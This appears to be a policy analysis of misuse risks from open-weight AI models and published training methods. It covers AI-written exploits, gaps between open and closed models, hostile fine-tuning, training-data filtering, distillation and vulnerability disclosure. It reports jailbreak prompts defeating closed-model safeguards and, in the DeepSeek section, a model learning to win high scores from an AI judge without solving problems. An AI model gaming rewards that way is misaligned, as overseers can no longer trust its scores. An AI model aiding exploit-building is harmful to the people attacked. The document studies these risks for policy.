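Skilled hackers can study a published repair to a program, work out which flaw it fixes, and write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to break in. Anthropic writes that the shortage of people who could do this was historically the main bottleneck, and that this bottleneck has largely disappeared. Its closed model Mythos Preview built 8 working exploits from 18 recent security fixes to the Firefox browser. From 21 fixes to the core of Windows, whose source code is not public, it produced 8 complete attacks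 that turned an ordinary user's access into full control.

Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, an open model, had turned Firefox fixes into working exploits for six releases of the browser, at about $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. The exploits needed only one click from the victim. In this case the model supplied most of what MacKenzie and Spinardi would have called tacit knowledge, or at least made it unnecessary.

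An exploit is only one step in an attack. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who is generally sympathetic to open models, notes that an attacker with the Firefox exploit has to set up a website and get people to visit it (Lambert 2026, *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*). A criminal who wants a ransom must also negotiate and collect the money without getting caught. But these steps are much easier than enriching uranium, and people already do them routinely.

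The position is less clear in biology. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) finds that the best models now outperform experts with doctorates at answering open-ended questions, writing protocols and advising on laboratory problems in chemistry and biology. The models can therefore supply a good deal of the understanding, but Hong's trial suggests that novices using the models of mid-2025 could not reliably turn this into finished laboratory work. The user still needs the organism, the equipment and practice. A trained biologist who already has these gains more from a model than a novice does, much as Anthropic concluded about Mythos Preview.

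A released model probably makes the least difference to nuclear weapons. It could help with the physics, but the Nth Country Experiment suggested in 1967 that good young physicists could produce a basic design from open literature. Fissile material was the greater obstacle, and a model cannot supply it. A model might be more useful for the engineering around enrichment, where Khan's customers struggled, but somebody would still have to make the parts. For a state that already has laboratories, the models are mostly a cheap source of extra labour.

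### How far open models trail closed ones

Closed models give defenders some protection only while the best open models are weaker. Researchers usually measure this gap in months. They test an open model, find the closed model with a similar score, and count the time between the two releases.

Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. From January to May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones on this index by an average of four months, or 8 points, which is about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Individual scores are much less certain than the average suggests. The open model Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6, with an uncertainty range of 148.4 to 159.3. GPT-5.5, a closed model released three days later, scored 158.2, within that range.

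AISI tests models' hacking ability separately, using its own tasks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) covers two open models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. One set of 70 short tasks ranges from work suited to people with little security experience to work for experts with more than ten years of it. GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well on these tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. That put GLM-5.2 four months behind and V4-Pro five.

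The longer test is a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps across about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older, and V4-Pro did worse than a model seven months older that had never led the field. AISI considers this test weaker evidence because AISI has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. The networks also have no defenders, so the results do not show how either model would do against a well-guarded company.

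The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also matched GLM-5.2's hacking ability to that of Opus 4.6, and its overall ability to that of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, which would be a gap of about six months. Lyptus Research put the gap for open models at 5.7 months, using 291 hacking tasks. Barry reported in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) that GLM-5.3, then the top open model on Epoch AI's hacking index, scored about the same as the best closed models had six or seven months earlier.

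| Measured by | Ability | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | about 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2 | General | about 6 months |
| AISI, models from January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6–10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | Hacking | 5.7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |

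The gap has been shorter than a year for some time, but the table doesn't clearly show whether it is shrinking. AISI and Epoch AI each measured it at two dates. AISI found that the gap in hacking narrowed, while Epoch AI found that the gap in general ability widened slightly. AISI's figures also rest on only a few models. Barry's figure for October 2026 may be higher than AISI's because the tests differ.

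A gap measured in months also does not show how much the closed models improved during that time. In April 2026 two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest advances in hacking that AISI had seen, and AISI warned that its results did not predict whether open models would make similar advances. Kimi K3, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released that summer, was better than GLM-5.2 but far behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder. In a joint test by AISI and CAISI, it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack, compared with 28.5 for the best American systems.

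Later tests show a smaller difference, at least for some tasks. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, citing WIRED, reports that in November 2026 the evaluation company Vals tested several models on two simulated corporate networks. An OpenAI model available only to approved users achieved about 81% of the objectives, and an open DeepSeek model achieved 73%. On the harder network, where the intruder had to cross from one company into another, the OpenAI model scored 27 out of 31 and the DeepSeek model scored 21. An attempt cost $2 or $3 with the DeepSeek model and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's.

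The same month, the Israeli security company A Security found that two open Chinese models matched or beat five closed ones at finding planted flaws in web applications. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* lists several reservations, including that the prices did not cover a full scan. The company also ran the models inside its own system of four cooperating agents, which may explain part of their success.

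The price of running a model matters when comparing it with a design. AISI estimated that one run of its long network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker who can afford hundreds of runs does not need a model that usually succeeds.

Nobody has tracked the gap between open and closed models as closely in biology as in hacking, and AISI cautions against extending its hacking results to other fields. As an illustration, if open models also trailed by four to seven months in biology, an open model as helpful to weapon-makers as Mythos 5, which Anthropic assessed in June 2026, would arrive between October 2026 and January 2027. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* cites the nonprofit SaferAI's finding that GLM-5.2 was a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on both hacking and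 biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's tasks, even with its original safeguards.

### Hostile fine-tuning

Testing a model only as released can underestimate what someone could modify it to do. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) describes the work. They trained one version on biology tasks relevant to creating a threat, and let it search the web. They trained another to solve hacking contests in which players break into deliberately vulnerable systems.

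Both retrained versions of gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had placed below its "High" danger level for biology and hacking. Compared with other open models, the retrained gpt-oss was slightly better at biology on some tests but did not substantially advance what was freely available. OpenAI cited these results as part of its reason for releasing gpt-oss.

OpenAI's test measured the right thing, which was how the modified model performed compared with models people could already download. OpenAI's engineers were also better at this kind of training than almost any attacker, so the result is a reasonable upper estimate for August 2025. But OpenAI ran the test itself and wanted to release the model. Comparing each new model with existing open models also hides the combined effect of many releases, because the baseline can rise with each one. The researchers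 measured performance only on computer-based tasks.

A worst-case test also goes out of date, because attackers can use training methods that appear later and data that newer models help them produce. Further training alone turned GLM-5.2 into GLM-5.3, and the improvement was large enough for Z.ai to advertise new hacking abilities. OpenAI's result for gpt-oss does not rule out somebody else making a similar improvement to that model.

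### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests only at the end of training, when it has already absorbed the dangerous material. A more thorough approach is to remove that material from the training data. Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues tried this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They filtered out documents about biological threats from the data, then used it to train models of 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

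*The Open-Weight Problem*, an explainer for policymakers, summarises the findings of O'Brien's team, which filtered text on dangerous biology out of models' training data. The filtered models did little better than guessing on tests of dangerous biological knowledge but kept their general abilities. Even after the team trained them on 300 million tokens (pieces of words) of text on the missing subject, they did much worse than models that had seen everything from the start. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

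A filtered model could still use the information if a user pasted in the relevant passages or the model could look them up. No defence that O'Brien's team tested held up against further training combined with supplied documents.

Filtering removes a model's knowledge of the virology literature, but the papers are still openly published, and the model can read any that a user supplies. An expert who knows which papers to supply would therefore lose little. A novice would lose more because he would not know what to look for, though a search tool could find much of it for him. Filtering therefore probably protects best against unskilled people who run a model offline.

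Filtering training data does not always work. Casper and colleagues report some successes in biology, but they also cite a finding by Wallace's team that one version of filtering had no effect on gpt-oss. They suggest that removing an entire scientific field has a more lasting effect than removing a narrow topic, and that details of the method matter. O'Brien's filter also removed many harmless documents. Filtering is even harder in computer security, because attackers and defenders use the same knowledge and a model without it would be less useful to both.

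### Models that design genomes and proteins

Some open models work with biological sequences instead of ordinary language. They predict how a protein will fold, or propose new proteins or stretches of DNA. A language model can explain a paper to a beginner, but a sequence model outputs a string of letters that is useless without training and a laboratory. Its user is in roughly the same position as the reader of a published design, who must still make and test the thing described.

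A 2025 experiment shows how much work remains after a model produces a design. Researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University used AI models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect only bacteria. They made and tested about 300 designs, and 16 worked. That is an impressive result for the models, but it took a skilled laboratory to find the 16.

Sceptics often argue that a capable reader could have found published information elsewhere. That may be true of a diagram, but the argument is weaker for a design model, because the new sequences it generates may not exist anywhere else. For a state with good laboratories, which has the least to gain from a chatbot, a design model could be the more valuable release.

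The Arc Institute released Evo 2 openly in 2025 and tried to reduce its risk by excluding viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms from its training data. James Black and colleagues tested this protection in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (2025) by training the model further on sequences from 110 viruses that infect humans. It became better at predicting human viruses it had not seen. They also tested how well it could recognise variants of the Covid-19 virus that escape the immune system, and it scored 0.6, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1.

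The missing ability was partly recoverable, but a score of 0.6 is of little practical use. The experiment used a method similar to that of *Deep Ignorance*, but its result is less encouraging, perhaps because virus genomes are short and a small collection of them contains much of what the model lacks. Neither experiment involved making anything in a laboratory.

### Who has used released models

The best-known case is ChatBIT, a Chinese model based on Llama, the open-weight model family of the American company Meta. In November 2024 Reuters reported on a paper by six Chinese researchers, some of them from institutes under the army's Academy of Military Science, who had trained an early, 13-billion-parameter version of Llama further on about 100,000 records of military dialogue. ChatBIT answered questions and was meant to help with intelligence and operational decisions. Meta's licence prohibited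 military use, but Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) observe in *Beyond the Binary* that such terms are often hard to enforce.

ChatBIT is good evidence that a foreign military research institute can adapt a released model to its own purposes, but much weaker evidence that doing so gave China a new capability. The researchers claimed that their model outperformed some others, but they did not explain how they had measured this or say whether anyone had put the model into service. Meta's head of AI research doubted that 100,000 records could achieve much. By the time the paper appeared, Chinese companies were publishing models at least as good as the version of Llama it used. Llama's release may have given the researchers an earlier start, but without it they would soon have had another model to use.

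The Chinese military has since turned to Chinese models. In October 2025 Reuters described research papers, patents and procurement notices, including military tenders, that mentioned DeepSeek. The state arms company Norinco had shown a military vehicle that used DeepSeek's technology for driving and combat support. A university in Xi'an claimed its DeepSeek system could assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, compared with 48 hours for human planners. Reuters could not verify the claims, and nobody has published results from the field.

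The Chinese government could presumably have got DeepSeek's help without a public release, so open weights were a convenience. They let many institutes and suppliers use the model without negotiating for access. Foreign armies are also free to use it, and if they are doing so, the release may have helped them more than it helped China.

Most of the known cases among armed groups and lone attackers involve ordinary chatbots. By July 2026 one counter-terrorism organisation had counted more than 30 plots or attacks in which somebody had used AI as a practical assistant. It linked more than 70 deaths to them, though AI did not necessarily make those deaths possible. In one clear case, in January 2025, an American special forces soldier blew up a truck outside a hotel in Las Vegas. He killed himself and injured seven people. Police found that he had asked ChatGPT, a closed service, about explosives.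 OpenAI said the answers contained information already available on the internet, and a soldier with his training presumably had other ways to learn it.

The record of known cases is biased, however, towards closed services, because the company may hold a copy of every question a suspect asked, and investigators can obtain it. A model on his own computer leaves no such copy, and he can wipe the machine. The scarcity of known cases with open models could therefore mean that attackers rarely use them, or that nobody finds out when they do. Casper and colleagues note that researchers have identified open models fine-tuned specifically for malicious tasks, but the existence of such a model does not show who used it or with what success.

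There appears to be no well-documented case of an armed group using a downloaded model to build a weapon it could not otherwise have built. As with Aum Shinrikyo, this is less reassuring than it sounds because few groups have tried. The models that might help them most are also very recent.

### The sceptics' case and what has changed

Sceptics about the danger of open weights point out that developers train the models mostly on public text, so a model can often tell a user only what a patient reader could have found. They can also cite the early trials of written plans and the main result of Hong's laboratory trial, none of which showed a significant benefit.

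Supporters of open release say that a lack of knowledge has seldom stopped people. Attackers have lacked materials, equipment, organisation and practice, none of which model weights provide. Capable states already have their own experts and, increasingly, their own models.

Closed models can also be misused. The Next Web reports that the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of prompts that defeated the safeguards of two leading closed models, whatever the question. If an attacker can get help from those models, an open model that trails them by several months adds less than a comparison with internet search alone would suggest. But the developer of a closed model can fix such a weakness once someone discovers it, and the attacker has to keep using a service that records his activity.

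The American government's review gave the sceptics some support. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, which President Biden had requested. It found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to conclude that restrictions would never be appropriate. The NTIA recommended that the government collect evidence, assess it regularly and be ready to act if the risks grew.

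Lambert made a bolder version of the argument in autumn 2026. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview that April, several commentators predicted disaster if criminals obtained it. Lambert argued that GLM-5.3 had reached the same level and its weights had been public for more than a month, yet little had changed. He wrote that even an accidental release of Mythos in April would have accelerated existing problems rather than created a new kind of danger.

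This is a fair test in principle, because the pessimists made a prediction that could fail, but its premise is doubtful. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, and Epoch AI's hacking index puts it six or seven months behind the best closed models. That makes it roughly equal to the best closed models of January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. A month is also a short time to detect a change in crime, since victims may take longer than that to discover an intrusion.

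Lambert partly revised his view at the end of October, after a rush of disclosures of critical software flaws led people to call the month "Black October". He wrote that "fine" understated the expensive period of repair ahead, though he still thought society would muddle through. It is unclear how many of those flaws people found with open models rather than closed ones, so the episode is stronger evidence about AI and hacking than about the release of weights.

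Since the NTIA's report, the sceptics' case has weakened most in computer security. In early 2024 Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little to the risk of automated flaw-finding. By late 2026 an open model could write working browser exploits for about $1,000 each, and two government institutes had found that the best open models were only months behind closed ones. The argument that the information was already public is weaker for these exploits, because they did not exist until the model wrote them.

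The sceptics' case on biology has changed less than it may appear. Developers now treat their strongest closed models as a possible source of significant help, and open models have improved too, though they still trail. Tests on computers support this concern, but the physical evidence is still Hong's trial, which used models that are now more than a year old. Repeating it with a current open model, fine-tuned as an attacker might fine-tune it, would be better evidence of the marginal risk of release than any further comparison of test scores.

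For nuclear weapons the argument stands almost as it did, since the hard parts are still material and industrial.

The government has done some of what the NTIA recommended. CAISI now assesses leading open models after their release, and it concluded that GLM-5.2 was still significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. But the White House's voluntary scheme for reviewing advanced models before release reportedly does not cover open models so far (The Next Web). Review before release is most useful for open models, because their developers cannot withdraw them afterwards.

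## What published training methods give to others

Chinese military researchers built ChatBIT on a model that Meta had released. A developer can instead publish a paper on how it trained a model and keep the model to itself. Readers of the paper may still learn enough to train one themselves.

### What a training paper contains

A typical training paper describes the model's architecture, the layout of its calculations, and gives a rough account of the training text and how the developer cleaned it. It describes the learning procedure, including the hyperparameters, which are settings such as how far the parameters move at each step. It often gives the number of chips and how long they ran. It usually omits the data itself, the engineering that keeps thousands of chips working together, and most of the failed attempts.

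Like the reader of a weapon design, the reader of a published training method has to supply the equipment, materials and staff. The equipment is computing power, which is expensive but easier for a company to rent than enriched uranium is to buy. The reader also finds out quickly whether an attempt has worked, because testing a model takes hours, whereas Aum Shinrikyo's biologists never knew what they had grown. But each failed attempt ties up chips for weeks, so a company or government can sustain many more failures than a small group can.

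### Two copies of GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, and published a paper about it. OpenAI at first released only the smallest of four versions, because it feared that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others or automate abuse on social media. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes the staged release. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August, and the largest, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November.

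By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. That month Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University with no experience of language modelling, released their own copy of the largest version. In *OpenGPT-2*, they and their colleagues explain that they adapted the code of Grover, a similar model from another university, and kept most of its settings. Training used about $50,000 worth of cloud computing, which Google provided.

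OpenAI kept its language model's training data private, and its paper gave few details of how it had cleaned the data. Graduate students at Brown University tried to contact the researchers but failed. They knew that OpenAI had collected web pages that Reddit users had linked to and others had voted for, so they built a similar collection. On most test texts, their copy of the model predicted words about as well as the original. They also published the collection as a public substitute for OpenAI's data. People were still downloading it nearly 500,000 times a month in 2023, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023).

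Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, tried to copy GPT-2 with at least as much hardware as the Brown students but did much worse. *Addendum* reports his results using a measure of how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. On three standard texts, GPT-2 scored 18.67, 8.63 and 36.51, while his copy scored 43.79, 109.47 and 202.29. He blamed details of OpenAI's training that he did not have, though he thought he had found the faults and could easily fix them. He decided not to release the model. Leahy had followed the paper as closely as he could, while the Brown students had working code from a similar model, which may explain much of the difference.

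Solaiman and her colleagues conceded that OpenAI could not rely on secrecy, because it had already described GPT-2 and motivated people could replicate it. They still thought that delaying the model's release had given researchers time to study the risks. They found little sign of misuse, and the people who discussed misuse on public forums showed little technical understanding. The people who could copy GPT-2 in 2019 were therefore mostly not the ones OpenAI had seen planning to misuse it. But OpenAI admitted that it could not observe governments or skilled criminals well.

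The cost of copying a given model also falls quickly. In January 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted by Willison (2026), estimated that GPT-2 had cost OpenAI about $43,000 to train in 2019. He could now train a slightly better model in three hours for about $73. Almost any small group could afford that, but by then anyone could download far stronger models for free.

### What publication saved the copiers of GPT-3

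OpenAI described GPT-3 in May 2020 but did not release its weights. The model was more than a hundred times larger than GPT-2. Ben Cottier's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (2022), a study for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, traced how similar models spread. DeepMind had a better model within seven months. The first successful attempt to copy GPT-3 itself, Meta's OPT-175B, took 23 months and scored about 2% lower than GPT-3 on average across 14 tests.

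Cottier estimated that training GPT-3 had cost OpenAI about $12 million in computing for the final run and $49 million with experiments and failed attempts included. For OPT the figures were $1.7 million and $6 million. New chips, up to six times as efficient, could account for most of the saving. So for every dollar on the final run, OpenAI had spent about three on experiments, and Meta still spent about two and a half:

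(49 − 12) ÷ 12 = 3.1

(6 − 1.7) ÷ 1.7 = 2.5.

These estimates are rough, but they give no sign that OpenAI's paper spared Meta most of the trial and error.

Cottier also estimated how much particular publications had helped other developers, or how much not having them had set those developers back. Several of his examples concern EleutherAI, a volunteer collective that tried to reproduce GPT-3 but only managed a model about a ninth of its size.

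| What was public or missing | Estimated effect | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Published hyperparameters | Saved EleutherAI 1 month | 0–3 months |
| Published hyperparameters | Saved a copier 8% of its total computing cost | 1–20% |
| No open training code | Delayed EleutherAI by 2 months | 1–6 months |
| No open training code | Delayed Meta by 2 weeks | 1–6 weeks |
| No large open dataset, or code to build one | Delayed EleutherAI by 4 weeks | 1–10 weeks |
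| The GPT-3 paper and earlier papers on the benefits of size | Without them, nobody else would have made the discovery for another 6 months | 1–18 months |

The missing code delayed EleutherAI about four times as long as Meta, probably because Meta had more engineers to write its own. DeepMind and Google needed even less help. Cottier judges that they already had the staff, data and computing power and lacked only the insight that making language models much larger would be so useful, so the news of GPT-3's success mattered more to them than the details.

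Money for computing was the main obstacle for everyone else, followed by expertise. Cottier estimated that computing cost about 16 times as much as salaries and 31 times as much as collecting the raw data. He thought a team with $10 million for computing would need only about four people with two years' experience of training large models. A team with $2 million could not afford mistakes, and would need talent and equipment that only the top three to seven laboratories had. He was 85% confident that in the first two years every publicly known model of this kind came from a company with more than $10 million, sometimes working with a university or a state body.

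Using such a model was much cheaper than training one. Cottier estimated that running BLOOM, an open model of GPT-3's size, cost about $240 a day, and that hundreds to thousands of people had the skills and money to run a model like it independently. By then, developers had used the published method to build around ten comparable models. Many more people could therefore use released weights than could use the method, though the method had helped some of those developers build the models they released.

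Most of Cottier's figures are his best guesses, based on nine models and on conversations or correspondence with about 30 specialists. He warned that many of the figures could be wrong by a factor of ten. He also believed that leading developers should publish less, which may have made him more likely to see publication as important.

### DeepSeek's recipe

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem at length before it answers, together with a paper on how to train one. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a procedure called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes 16 answers to each question, and a program gives each answer a score, or reward. The training then makes above-average answers more likely and below-average ones less likely, by an amount that depends on

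A = (r − mean) ÷ standard deviation,

where r is the answer's reward and the mean and standard deviation are those of the 16 rewards. Suppose that four answers are right and score 1, and the other twelve score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer gets an A of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are right, or all wrong, the rewards do not differ and the model has nothing to learn from. The questions must therefore be neither too easy nor too hard for the model, and choosing them is a large part of the work.

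A first version, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the AIME, a mathematics contest for American high-school students. It ran on 512 Nvidia H800 chips for about 198 hours, and R1 took another 80:

512 × (198 + 80) = 142,336 chip-hours.

At $3 an hour, about what Karpathy paid for a similar chip, that is roughly $430,000. This excludes the cost of experiments and of the base model, which DeepSeek had already trained at far greater expense.

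The paper also reported some failed approaches. For example, when DeepSeek used another AI model to judge the reasoning, the model in training learned to get high scores without solving the problem. A published warning like this can save a reader weeks, as one about rough electrodes would have for the laser builders.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical guide, calls R1 "fully open-source". That is too generous, according to Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1*, who surveyed the attempts to copy it. DeepSeek had not released its training data or, at the time, many of the settings, some of which it published later. Other teams nevertheless made copies within about three months, most of them small. Some trained an existing model on answers that R1 had written. Their scores on the 2024 AIME, in per cent, were:

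| Project | Training examples | Model with 32 billion parameters | Model with 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own small models | 800,000 | 72.6 | 55.5 |
| AM | 1.4 million | 72.7 | – |
| Light-R1 | about 79,000 | 73.0 | – |
| OpenThoughts | 114,000 | 68.0 | 31.3 |
| Bespoke-Stratos | about 17,000 | 63.3 | 20.0 |
| S1k-1.1 | 1,000 | 56.7 | – |
| Open-R1 | up to 220,000 | – | 36.7 |

The best copies with 32 billion parameters equalled DeepSeek's own model of that size, while the smallest copies fell well short. A difference of a few points means little, since the contest has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points. Only Light-R1 explicitly reported removing test questions from its training data, so some of the other scores may be too high. None of the teams had copied the full R1, whose base model has 671 billion parameters.

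Other teams used reinforcement learning, as DeepSeek had, instead of training on R1's answers. The survey by Zhang, Deng and colleagues compares 15 such models. Fourteen started from weights that another company had released, mostly Alibaba's Qwen models, and only the electronics company Xiaomi used its own base model. These teams learned from DeepSeek's paper which method worked, but all except Xiaomi relied on another company to pay for the most expensive part, training the base model. A small group can therefore get much more from a published training method when it can also download a capable model.

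Some published training methods work best where a program can check the answers, as in mathematics and coding. Hacking also qualifies, because an attack on a test system either works or fails. A laboratory experiment gives no such automatic score. These methods are therefore probably more useful for building a better hacking model than a better biology adviser.

### Distillation, theft and staff who move

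An unpublished method can still spread. Researchers who change jobs take their knowledge with them, including what they remember of failed experiments. In June 2026 Noam Shazeer, whose work underpinned much of modern generative AI, left Google DeepMind for OpenAI, as The Information (2026) reported. It is hard to measure how much a competitor learns from such a move. Cottier left espionage and leaks out of his study because they did not seem to have mattered by 2022, though successful thieves have good reason to hide what they have done.

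Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. It requires access to the stronger model but not to its weights or to any paper about it. Most of the teams that copied DeepSeek's small models did this openly, and DeepSeek's licence allowed it.

Anthropic restricts access to its models but has accused three Chinese companies of distilling them. According to its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, of which MiniMax held about 13 million, Moonshot 3.4 million and DeepSeek 150,000. Anthropic said DeepSeek had asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, which would make good training material. MiniMax allegedly switched nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release.

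Anthropic identified the companies from internet addresses, payment patterns and other account data, and said industry partners had confirmed some of the findings. It published counts and descriptions but not the underlying records, so outsiders cannot check its findings. It also had an interest in the conclusion, since it competes with these companies and supports American export controls on chips.

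Lichtenberg (2026) wrote in Fortune that Anthropic's accusation was part of a long dispute over the line between fraud and standard industry practice. Anthropic calls distillation legitimate and widely used when a company applies it to its own models, but objects to the false accounts and the breach of its terms. OpenAI had made a similar complaint about DeepSeek in January 2025. DeepSeek's researchers later replied that R1 had not learned from copied OpenAI reasoning, though the web text used to train its base model would have included some AI-written material.

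Even if Anthropic's counts are right, they do not show how much the companies gained. The S1k-1.1 team got useful results from 1,000 well-chosen examples, so 150,000 exchanges could matter a good deal, but that team started from a model that was already good at mathematics. Anthropic claimed that the Chinese companies' rapid progress depended "in significant part" on American models. Only the accused companies could test this claim, by training the same model with and without the disputed data and comparing the results.

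### Whether secrecy has widened the gap

The leading laboratories now disclose less than they used to. In every case Cottier studied, the developers had published the architecture, hyperparameters and details of the training process. He gave a 70% chance that the top three would become more closed, because they wanted to protect their lead and commercial secrets, avoid regulation and prevent misuse. Stanford's institute for AI research, HAI (2026), found that developers no longer disclosed the training code, dataset size, parameter count or training time for several of the most compute-intensive systems, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

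The best open models still trail the best closed ones by only a few months, so the gap does not appear to have widened much. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes the leading models as nearly indistinguishable and open-weight models as more competitive than ever. It also warns that models are reaching the maximum score on many tests, which would make them look more alike than they are. Laboratories can also hold back their strongest models, which a comparison of released models would miss.

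These trends do not isolate the effect of secrecy, because other companies also bought more chips, hired experienced staff and read the papers that Chinese laboratories continued to publish. The gap might have been smaller still if OpenAI and Google had published everything.

Reasoning models are a more useful case because one laboratory kept its method secret and another soon published its own. OpenAI previewed its o1 model in September 2024 without explaining its training method. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, which performed comparably. DeepSeek had skilled staff, thousands of chips and a strong base model, and it knew from o1 that the approach could work. It may also have had help from distillation, if OpenAI's complaint was justified. Most of the smaller teams in the survey published their copies only after DeepSeek had explained its method and released its weights. OpenAI's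 secrecy therefore probably delayed those teams more than it delayed DeepSeek, but only until DeepSeek published.

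## Whether publication helps defenders more than attackers

Software companies, hospitals and health ministries also read published research. Whether they gain more than attackers depends heavily on the field, because a programmer can often repair a software flaw in weeks, while developing a vaccine may take years or fail.

### What defenders need

Shevlane and Dafoe first ask whether defenders would have had the knowledge anyway. A publication can suggest a remedy to them or warn them of a danger. A warning is most useful when a system has many hidden weaknesses and its owners do not know which ones matter, and of little use when there is one danger that everybody already knows about.

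Defenders also need a remedy. Their chance of finding one depends on how many more people look for it after publication, and on whether a small change would remove the weakness or it is part of the basic design. If nobody can remove the weakness, it still matters whether defenders can detect an attack. They also have to spread the remedy, which is easy for a company that changes its own website and hard if millions of people each have to do something.

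In 2003 the computer scientist Matt Blaze published a way for someone with one ordinary key to a building to work out the master key. He knew of no complete fix except giving up master keys, which would have meant changing the locks in each building by hand. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, but Blaze came from computer security, where researchers normally publish flaws. A software company can usually write a fix quickly and send it out over the internet, and an attacker might well have found the flaw independently. Shevlane and Dafoe think these conditions make a reasonable case for publishing software flaws once the company has had time to prepare a fix. Uranium enrichment is at the other extreme, because a centrifuge drawing does not help anyone build better shelters against a nuclear attack.

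In 2020, AI researchers were borrowing arguments from computer security to settle their own dispute over publication. One of the students who copied GPT-2 criticised OpenAI's staged release by pointing out that software researchers often wait only about a month before publishing a vulnerability. Shevlane and Dafoe, writing that year, objected that misuse of AI often exploits social habits, which can't be updated over the internet as software can. In one case, criminals imitated a chief executive's voice on the telephone to trick a company into sending money. This worked because people recognise each other by voice, a habit nobody wants to give up.

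Automatic detection is only a partial defense against AI-made material. The researchers who built Grover, a model that writes fake news, filtered its articles through a detector and found that those that got through were harder to detect. A forger with a free copy of the detector could do the same. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing computer security research. They counted only effects on security, leaving out benefits such as faster science, which the 1982 National Academies panel thought served American security better than secrecy.

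Their argument fits imitation voices and fake news better than it fits models that attack software. A hacking model usually exploits ordinary flaws, which a company can repair once it knows about them. But when a developer releases a hacking model, software companies learn only that somebody may soon find flaws in their products, and they have to run the model on their own code to find out which. The evidence on published flaws is therefore only partly relevant to open models.

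### What happens after someone publishes a software flaw

Publishing software flaws makes companies fix them faster. In a 2010 study, the economist Ashish Arora and colleagues found that once a flaw was public, the company was about two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment.

Publication also brings attacks. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) summarises a 2012 study by Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraş, who used records from 11 million computers to find 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before disclosure. The attacks had gone on for 312 days on average. After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000. This increase is not typical, because somebody had already thought these flaws worth attacking.

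Most published flaws attract no known attacks. CIO Dive reports an estimate by the security company VulnCheck that attackers exploited less than 1% of flaws in 2025. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, followed 9,246 flaws in the products of large American firms and found public exploit code for 4.6% of them and known attacks on 2.4%. Publishing exploit code makes an attack easier, but attackers use only some of the published code.

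The time between publication and attack seems to be getting shorter. The table combines VulnCheck figures reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* with figures from the security company Rapid7 (2026) and from Infosecurity Magazine's article on Rapid7's report, *AI-Enabled Adversaries Compress Time-to-Exploit Following Vulnerability Disclosure*.

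| Measure | Year before | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited flaws that attackers used on or before the day of disclosure (VulnCheck) | 23.6% | 29.0% |
| Newly disclosed severe flaws with confirmed attacks (Rapid7) | 71 | 146 |
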